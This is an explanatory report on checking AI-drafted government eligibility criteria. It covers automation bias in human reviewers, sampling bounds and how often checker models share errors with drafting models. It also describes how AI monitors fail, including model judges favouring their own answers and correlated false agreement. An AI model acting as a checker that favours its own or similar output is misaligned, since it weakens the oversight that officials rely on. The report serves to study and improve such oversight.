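Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and search less for contrary evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on aircraft cockpits. They described people using a machine's cue as a shortcut instead of looking carefully.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students flew a simulated aircraft with gauges that were always accurate. Some also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions, usually correctly. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the same events among students who had only the gauges. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of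 the time.

The home-repair draft could produce both kinds of failure. C2 doesn't mention tenants who are responsible for repairs, so a reviewer who relies on the draft for the relevant issues will not think of those tenants. C3 gives a wrong number, though the right one is in plain view in section 7, as the gauges were.

The same group later tested several remedies. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), participants who expected to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), two-person crews did no better than people working alone. Training about the bias reduced errors from following bad instructions, but not errors made when the computer gave no prompt. If these results carry over to drafting, training will help more with C3 than with C2, and a second signature may add little.

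Citations should help by leading reviewers to evidence outside the draft, but only if reviewers open them. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summaries on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Officials with a duty to check will surely open links more often than ordinary searchers, but we can't assume how much more often without looking at the logs.

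Citations can also do harm when reviewers don't check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, and those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Section numbers beside the home-repair criteria could likewise make a busy official trust the criteria more, even if the sections cited are irrelevant.

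#### What changes how people check

A warning works better when it concerns a particular answer. In an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still followed some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" is even more impersonal, and a reviewer who sees it on every page will presumably stop reading it.

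Highlighting can direct attention to doubtful passages. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had people research and compare products with either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. People with the AI tool were faster and about as accurate when its information was sound, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a second experiment, coloured highlighting based on the model's confidence substantially increased how often people spotted wrong information. This depends on the model's confidence being low where the text is wrong. Highlighting would mark "12 months" if the model gave that figure a probability of 0.6, but it could not mark the omission of the exception in section 4(2), because there would be no text to colour.

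In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on an AI system's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanation each reduced reliance on wrong answers. When an agency asks a drafting model to justify each criterion, the justifications will therefore probably make reviewers more accepting unless they also give reviewers something to check.

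The most direct remedy is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they could see the AI system's suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the suggestions did. People also liked them least, which may be why few commercial tools work this way.

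In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays, either seeing an AI system's findings from the start or seeing them only after recording a provisional view. Those who recorded a view first were less likely to agree with the system, even when it was right. Recording a view did not make the task take longer.

For the home-repair grant, the official would read section 7 and write down the deadline before opening the draft. She would then have "24 months" on paper when she came to C3. If she did the same with section 4, she would probably note the exception too. This takes longer than reading X-rays in a different order, because she has to do part of the drafting herself.

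Independence matters most for C4, where there is no statute to check the reviewer's judgment against. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. An official who first sees the ranking of older homes in a finished paragraph may come to sincerely agree with it, and would then truthfully report the view as her own.

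### Whether the reviewer could reject the draft

An official may notice that C2 is wrong and approve it anyway. Rejecting it could mean missing a deadline, annoying a superior or rewriting the criterion without help.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants who had to correct the suggestions they flagged as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them, so even this small amount of extra work had an effect. Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. To spare reviewers the extra work, an agency could let them send a criterion back with a one-line objection and have someone else repair it.

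From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Counsellors could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The program may have been right in most cases, so the low rate doesn't prove that counsellors accepted its results without checking them. But people's circumstances vary so much that it is hard to believe three groups fitted more than 99% of them.

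Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official at the Transportation Department, told an AI summit in January 2026 that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down, ProPublica reports. He predicted that people would eventually only monitor interactions between AI systems. Staff who work to a 30-day target and hear a senior official describe their review this way will reasonably conclude that rejecting a draft is unwelcome.

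### Green's critique of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green makes two objections. The first, an empirical one, is that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and are poor at judging which is which. The second is that the policies nonetheless make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, by promising a human safeguard, and shift blame from the people who chose the system to the front-line worker who failed to catch its mistake.

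Green would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal. The Transportation Department's August policy falls short of this standard because it requires a qualified employee to validate the output but offers no evidence that such employees can do so.

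The best evidence against Green's first objection comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there saw a computed risk score for each family and decided whether to investigate. A software fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined the records and found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. The workers had two advantages over a proofreader who sees only the draft. They had other information about each family, and their job was to make the decision themselves.

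In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that a human overseer can be effective with enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. If they are right, an agency could repair oversight instead of giving up on it. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are fallible and may have bad incentives, and proposes designing institutions on that assumption, including by having other people oversee the overseers.

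*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. These include giving reasons, treating the people affected with dignity, slowing the process down and taking responsibility. An official who explains a refusal to the tenant does something worthwhile even if she is no better than the software at spotting a wrong deadline. This is a good reason to keep her in the process, but it does not support the claim that her review verified the criteria, because that claim is about errors.

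Green's proposal has a practical weakness because a small municipality cannot run an experiment before every use of a chatbot. The municipality could still ask a vendor for experimental results, or hide a few known errors in a trial draft and see how many its own staff find. The trial takes an afternoon and tests whether staff catch errors, which the assurance from human review depends on.

### What a clean sample proves

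An agency can check a random sample of criteria when it cannot check them all. For example, if a drafting model has written 400 criteria, a reviewer might examine 60 chosen at random and find no fault.

If a share *p* of all the criteria is faulty, and the reviewer always recognises a fault, the chance of 60 clean results in a row is approximately (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

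(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Finding no faults in a sample of 60 therefore lets the agency rule out, with 95% confidence, only a fault rate above about 5%, or some 20 of the 400 criteria. The 5% comes from a quick approximation, 3 divided by the sample size. An exact calculation for a fixed batch of 400 lowers the limit slightly, to 18 faulty criteria.

The weak point is the assumption that the reviewer recognises every fault she meets. If she catches only a share *d* of them, the sample bounds *d* × *p*, so the agency has to divide that bound by *d* to get a bound on *p*.

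| Share of faults the reviewer catches | Upper bound on the fault rate | Criteria out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | about 20 |
| Half | 9.7% | about 39 |
| One third | 14.6% | about 58 |

The last row uses roughly the rate that Biro and colleagues measured among doctors. An agency can estimate its own rate by planting faults. If reviewers find 10 of 20 planted faults, *d* is about one half, with a wide margin of error. But planted faults are often more obvious than natural ones, particularly if the person planting them tends to plant wrong numbers rather than missing exceptions.

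Tighter bounds require reviewing many more criteria. To rule out four or more faulty criteria among the 400 with 95% confidence, a perfect reviewer would have to examine about 210 and find them all clean. To be 95% sure of catching a single faulty criterion, she would have to examine 380. Sampling is a sensible way to decide whether a batch is good enough to keep working on, but it is not a good way to clear a rule that could shut out hundreds of households by itself. The agency should check every such rule individually and sample the rest.

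To estimate how often the draft leaves something out, the reviewer needs a second sample, drawn from the provisions of the statute.

### When checking costs more than drafting

A person who drafts a criterion by hand reads the statute first, so much of the checking happens during the writing. When a model drafts the criterion, someone still has to read the statute, and must also compare it with a text they didn't write.

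Suppose, with invented figures, that an official needs 30 minutes to draft each of the 400 criteria and a colleague needs five minutes to check each one. The total is about 233 hours. With a model, an hour of prompting replaces the drafting, but each criterion needs a fuller check because nobody has yet read the source. If each check takes 20 minutes and one criterion in ten needs 30 minutes of repair, the total is about 154 hours, and the agency saves about a third of its time. If the law is scattered across several statutes and each check takes 40 minutes, the total is about 288 hours, which is longer than the work would take without the model.

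The time saved depends mainly on how long it takes to check a criterion, and drafting speed hardly matters. Cutting the hour of prompting to 20 minutes would save only 40 minutes in total. The Transportation Department's claim about 20-minute drafts is therefore almost no help in estimating how soon it could responsibly issue a rule.

Experiments show that AI saves time in some kinds of work and loses it in others. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave 127 law students six legal tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview raised the students' productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the tasks, but it also introduced more hallucinations into their work. A supervisor would therefore have to spend some of the time saved checking that work.

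*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by the research organisation METR in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. AI programming tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason for an agency to time its reviewers instead of asking them whether the model saves time.

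Checking takes little effort when a reviewer can confirm an answer much faster than she could have produced it. C3 is easy to check if the model quotes section 7, since finding "24 months" takes a minute. In five experiments with 731 people, most of which used mazes, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people followed wrong suggestions less often when the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves. Agencies can reduce the effort further by having a program run test cases, or by giving a draft to someone who already knows the statute well. A checker model can also narrow down what people read, as long as it finds the faults.

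C2 takes longer because the reviewer has to look for what is missing, and the search has no obvious end. C4 hardly benefits, because officials would still need as many meetings as before to decide whether a poorer household in a newer home should wait.

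## What it means when a second model agrees

An agency with 400 criteria to check may give the draft and the statute to a checker model instead of a person. If the checker accepts a criterion, officials can argue that the criterion is probably right because two models agree. That argument holds only if the checker is able to judge the criterion and makes its mistakes on different criteria from the drafting model.

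### Whether the checker can judge the claim

A checker can only judge criteria against the text it receives. If the agency gives it the extract of section 4(2) that stops at the comma, it will accept C2. Two models from different companies would both make this mistake, because the extract is incomplete. The agency can easily avoid this by giving the checker the whole statute from the official database.

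A second model asked only to compare each criterion with its source will miss any provision that no criterion cites, as would a human auditor doing the same check. Even if the model accepts every criterion, that is no evidence that the list is complete.

Some claims are also easier to check than others. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 language models that solved problems and judged solutions on nine benchmarks, and found that checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles. A sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, whereas checking a specialised fact in chemistry takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. C3 is like the sudoku, while a claim that a criterion fits all the relevant court rulings is more like the chemistry fact.

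### The rate of false agreement

False agreement occurs when two checkers accept the same false claim. An official who reviews only their disagreements will never see that claim.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain how to calculate the rate of shared error. In a set of false claims, model 1 accepts a share p₁ and model 2 accepts a share p₂. Each model scores 1 for every claim it accepts and 0 for every claim it rejects. The error correlation, *r*, is the correlation between the two models' scores across the set.

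A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. For scores of 0 and 1, the covariance is the rate at which both scores are 1, which is the false agreement rate FA, minus p₁p₂. The standard deviation of a score that averages p is √(p(1 − p)). So:

r = (FA − p₁p₂) ÷ [√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))]

Rearranging gives:

FA = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that would occur by chance. The rest comes from a tendency to fail on the same claims.

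Suppose model 1 accepts 10% of false claims and model 2 accepts 5%. The standard deviations are 0.3 and about 0.218.

| Error correlation | False agreement | Per 1,000 false claims | Model 2's errors that model 1 exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 5 | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | 25 | about half |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 50 | none |

False agreement cannot exceed 5%, because model 2 accepts only 50 of the 1,000 claims. Below that ceiling, the rate of false agreement can vary tenfold even if each model's error rate stays the same. So an agency that knows how accurate its models are, but not how their errors overlap, has little idea how reliable their agreement is.

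### How often models make the same mistakes

Raw agreement is a poor guide to shared error, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Error consistency, a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on, corrects for this:

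(observed match − expected match) ÷ (1 − expected match)

If the results actually match on 91% of questions, error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between independence and a perfect match.

This measure treats two different wrong answers as a match. But if one model wrongly gives the deadline as 12 months and another wrongly gives it as 18, an official who compares the answers will at least notice a problem. Goel and colleagues therefore propose a measure that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

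Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard, the average was about 60%. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

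Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and other shared characteristics. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. The 33% baseline somewhat favors the argument, because question-writers design some wrong options to be tempting, and people would tend to choose those too. But an agency still has a problem if every model tends to make the same mistake, and the 12 months in C3 may well be such a mistake.

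Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their average error correlation was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

A second model with a different design may also make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. All five scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. For one decision model, Jev, the researchers examined its 84 most confident errors on the tests with graded scales. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev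 in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the models' errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Some of these "errors" are open to dispute. Where several people had rated a text, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. The models may have shared a defensible reading of the criteria that differed from the average rater's. If so, the errors are less alarming, but the models' agreement is still poor evidence of what human raters would decide.

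### When one model wrote the text

The formula describes two models that judge the same fixed list of claims, but a draft contains only statements that the drafting model produced. That model has already failed to filter out any false criteria that remain in the draft, so the value of a second check depends on how often the checker accepts those particular errors.

As a rough guide, treat writing a false criterion as equivalent to accepting one. The share of the drafting model's errors that the checker also accepts is then FA ÷ p₁. With the same rates as before, and 40 false criteria in a draft of 400:

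| Error correlation | Drafting errors the checker accepts | False criteria left, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2 |
| 0.3 | about 25% | about 10 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 20 |

Even if a vendor truthfully reports that its checker accepts only 5% of false claims in a general test, the same checker could accept 25% of the false claims in this draft. The agency should therefore test a checker on mistakes its own drafting model has made.

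Gorbett and colleagues tested only fixed claims and note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's text. Lu and colleagues' study is closer to the drafting case because its models judged solutions that models had written. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. In the middle row of the table, if the checker accepts all 360 correct criteria and 10 false ones, the correct share rises from 90% of all criteria to 97.3% of accepted ones, a gain of 7.3 points.

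The gain was smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions. When one model checked another, it accepted more wrong solutions the more closely the two models' solutions resembled each other. Self-checking may help less partly because some models already check their work as they write, which leaves less for a second pass to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 family's answers. The models tested were open models with up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most are now well behind the best systems.

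#### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output more favourably than other judges do. A strong model may also rank its own answer first because that answer is best, so self-preference is easy to confuse with good judgement. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses several attempts to separate the two.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested whether models favour their own answers by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without seeing which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the seven other models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it.

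All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Removing the scoring criteria did not eliminate the effect, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced it only slightly. Hiding the drafting model's name from the checker is therefore unlikely to help. Models may favour their own answers because they apply much the same standards when judging as when writing. A model that tends to drop exceptions to keep a rule short may also score such a rule highly. However, the experiment measured rankings of medical answers, so it does not show how many false criteria a model would accept.

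Judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues found this for all nine judges they tested, even after adjusting for the evaluated model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen without any recognition of style, when a judge marks a wrong answer as right because it would have given the same answer itself.

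### Whether to use a model from another family

Agencies often hear that the checker should come from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from five families. The researchers recorded each model's yes-or-no answers on whether claims from five datasets were true. They also used two kinds of probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, and fitted them on claims with known answers.

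| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models across families reliably reduced the correlation but barely changed false agreement, because correlation accounts for only about half of it. In the formula, the product p₁p₂ accounts for the rest. With logistic probes, false agreement rose slightly. Two families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs. They were less accurate than average, which raised p₁p₂ for that group. When the researchers left them out, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pairing.

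Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which pair is used matters far more than whether the two models share a family. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

This seems to conflict with the larger gains Lu and colleagues found across families, but the tasks differ. When a checker judges text that another model wrote, coming from a different family also helps it avoid some of the bias towards familiar solutions. That bias cannot arise in the same way with claims from a fixed dataset. A checker from another family is a sensible default for drafts, but the agency shouldn't assume that its errors are independent.

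### Finding shared errors without an answer key

An agency can't calculate false agreement for a new draft because it doesn't know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial workaround, which they call the consistency floor.

The agency writes claims in contradictory pairs, so that exactly one claim in each pair is true:

- The statute allows an application 15 months after the damage.
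- The statute does not allow an application 15 months after the damage.

It then gives each claim to each checker separately. A checker that accepts both claims has contradicted itself and must be wrong about one of them, which we can tell without reading section 7. If both checkers accept both claims, they have both accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and the true rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

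The floor misses what the researchers call shared flips. If a statute allows an application, but both checkers reject the claim that it does and accept the claim that it does not, they are both wrong but consistent. Without an answer key, their verdicts look the same as correct ones. Suppose two checkers judge 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false in each pair, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In six of those, both also accept the true claim, and in the other four, at least one rejects it. The floor counts only the six, so it is 6%, while false agreement is 10%.

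In the experiments, the models tended to answer yes, which produced many contradictions and made the floor look more effective than it was. After the researchers corrected for this, the floor captured 30% to 78% of the models' false agreement, depending on the dataset. On the harder datasets, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. The models answered yes or no without written reasoning, and current commercial systems would probably do better.

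Although a high floor proves there is a problem, a low one is only weak evidence that there isn't. A developer can train a model to answer contradictory claims consistently, and the floor will then fall towards zero even if the model is often wrong.

The pairs also need careful wording. "Some renting households qualify" and "some renting households do not qualify" are both true under section 4(2), so a checker is right to accept both. If the agency treated them as opposites, it would count two correct verdicts as an error.

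### Adding more checkers

The least useful extra opinion comes from the same model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which computer science students asked models the same difficult questions 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, about three quarters of the time GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. Agreement between attempts was a positive but weak sign of correctness for every model. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so the exact error rate is out of date.

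Different models add more, though less than their number suggests. Statisticians express this as an effective number of judges. If *k* judges have the same spread of errors and an average error correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k times that of one judge. For *n* independent judges, it would be 1 ÷ n times. Setting the two equal gives:

n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

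Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking a citation. The average error correlation on 1,000 items was 0.391, so the effective number of judges was 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

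The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. An agency that skipped human review whenever nine checkers agreed would take on a much larger risk than it would calculate by multiplying their error rates.

Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, and the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the errors may be minority readings. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.67. Simulated panels of ten people had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the same kinds of task, so people also share errors, but to a lesser extent.

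With three or more checkers, the correlations between pairs are no longer enough to calculate how often all of them fail. Suppose three checkers each accept two of four false claims:

| False claim | Checkers that accept it, case 1 | Checkers that accept it, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | A and B | A, B and C |
| Second | A and C | A |
| Third | B and C | B |
| Fourth | none | C |

In both cases, every pair of checkers shares exactly one error, as independence predicts, so every pairwise correlation is zero. No false claim gets past all three checkers in case 1, but one in four does in case 2.

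In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that pairwise correlations between models don't determine how often all of them fail together. In a test of 67 models, all of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics questions, more than twice the rate predicted by a standard statistical model based on those correlations. The result rests on only 17 questions, and a mistake in the answer key would look exactly like a universal failure. Still, an agency with three checkers should count how often all three accept a known error, rather than estimate it from pairs.

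### Why a second model can still be worth having

A second checker can help even if its errors are not independent of the first's, though agreement would be much stronger evidence if they were. In the first worked example, model 2 alone accepts 5% of false claims. If the agency sends a criterion to an official whenever either model rejects it, the two models together accept only about 2.5%, even with an error correlation of 0.3. Under this rule, adding a checker can never increase the number of false claims accepted.

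Adding a second model can also increase false alarms. If each model wrongly rejects 4% of correct criteria, the two together will flag between 4% and 8% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. For 360 correct criteria, that is up to about 29 unnecessary reviews instead of 14.

Better accuracy also reduces false agreement by itself. Suppose the agency replaces model 2 with one that accepts only 2% of false claims. Even if model 1 shared all of the new model's errors, false agreement would be 2%, lower than the 2.5% with the less accurate but more independent model. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, false agreement was 13.3% with the models' own answers and 9.1% with probes, and nearly all of the improvement came from lower error rates.

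The results from Hossain and colleagues on 400 pairs of responses show the same trade-off in panels that decide by majority vote.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges based on small open models | 63% | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% |

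The three strong models share far more of their errors than the ten weak judges do, but their majority vote is right much more often. The comparison slightly understates the ten judges' accuracy, because the researchers counted tied votes as wrong. Diversity did help on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate. The mixed panel scored 71.3% on those pairs, and the three strong models scored 68.0%.

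Panels also vary in whether they beat their best member. On two of Kohli's three language datasets, the best single model beat the panel by several points, and on the third they were almost level. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, the panel outperformed all 21 of its combinations of model and prompt, even though their effective number was only about 2.6. An agency can't tell which model is best until it has trusted answers to test them against, so a panel may be the safer choice until then.

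Cost may be the deciding factor, since Rao and Callison-Burch found that the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. Using a decision model for the cases in which it was confident and a language model for the rest often cut costs by more than half. But it improved accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 points in the main comparisons, even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off after seeing the results.

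### Where agreement has nothing to confirm

All of these calculations assume that each claim is true or false. If two models both take the undefined "income" in section 4(1) to mean income before tax, their agreement shows that models readily produce this reading, but not which reading a court would adopt. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on all seven of their tests with graded scales, the automated judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. Models can evidently share a way of reading a text that differs from how people read it.

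Agreement between models tells us even less about C4, which is a policy choice. p₁ and p₂ don't apply to it because there is no false claim for a model to accept. Two models might both favour homes built before 1980 because they learned from similar writing about old houses. If a third model ranked applicants by income instead, its disagreement wouldn't show an error in C4.

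## How well checker models find faults, alone and with people

Two rates describe how well a checker model performs on a draft. Its detection rate, or recall, is the share of faulty criteria that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound criteria that it flags. An agency needs both rates, and a rough estimate of how many of the draft's criteria are faulty, to judge how likely a flagged criterion is to be faulty and how likely an unflagged one is to be sound.

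### How often a flag is right

Suppose a drafting model has written 1,000 criteria, 50 of which are faulty, and a checker model flags 80% of the faulty criteria and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or about 30%. Sound criteria outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so a false-alarm rate of 10% is enough to swamp the correct flags. If *b* is the share of criteria that are faulty, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

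share of flags that are right = bs ÷ (bs + (1 − b)f)

Each flag is therefore less reliable when the draft has fewer faults. If only 10 of the 1,000 criteria were faulty, the same checker would raise 107 flags, and eight of them would be right.

The checker is still useful in the first example. Officials read 135 criteria instead of 1,000, and the fault rate among the criteria it passes is 1.2% instead of 5%. But ten faults get through, and officials who find that seven flags in ten are false may start to dismiss real ones too.

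Overall accuracy is misleading here. The checker gives the right verdict on 895 of the 1,000 criteria (89.5%), while a program that approved everything would be right on 95%.

### Checking citations

The cheapest citation checkers to run are small programs that score how well a passage supports a statement. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight of them on four sets of AI-written answers that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. Each program's result is the chance that it scores a random supported statement above a random unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

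One program, trained to recognise whether one text follows from another, scored 0.90 on short claims, the best of the eight programs, but 0.53 on a set of long answers. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts, scored 0.69 on the short claims and 0.91 on the long answers. Length alone does not explain the switch, because the first program was the best again on a different set of long answers. When the researchers picked the program with the best average on three sets and used it on the fourth, it scored an average of 0.17 below the best program for that set. A vendor's benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how its checker will perform on an agency's statutes.

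Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to judge the same kind of support, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 across the four sets. It scored above chance on every set, but it cost about 100 times as much as the small programs and returned no usable score for 15% of the items.

In a further test by Ding and colleagues, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 items. Agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa to correct for chance, was 0.83 between the two models but only about 0.47 between the models and the human labels. The models matched the human labels on roughly nine in ten items from the easiest set and six in ten from the hardest. The researchers recommend testing candidate checkers on a human-labelled sample of the material they will check.

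A checker can also fail by rejecting correct citations. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on passages from computer science papers, with the references that the human writers had used. GPT-4o accepted 16–17% of the correct references when it had only the cited paper's abstract, and 36–38% when it had the full text. It accepted no incorrect ones, but an agency using this checker would spend most of its time on false alarms.

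The same team then built an agent that could search inside papers and read the text around a passage, and tested it on finding the missing reference for each of 130 passages. It found the original reference 68.1% of the time with DeepSeek-R1 and 45.1% with GPT-4o, while people found it 69.2% of the time. Both models are now old, and the agent's figures understate how often it found usable support, because some of its other suggestions were also suitable.

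### Checking compliance with written policies

Checking whether something complies with a policy is closer to checking a criterion against a statute. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) simulated an airline's booking assistant with 20 rules to follow. A judge model checked compliance with four of the rules, including one that required the assistant to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking and one that prohibited it from revealing internal price codes.

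Two of the researchers then labelled 208 cases themselves and disagreed on one. The table compares the judge's labels with theirs on the other 207.

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

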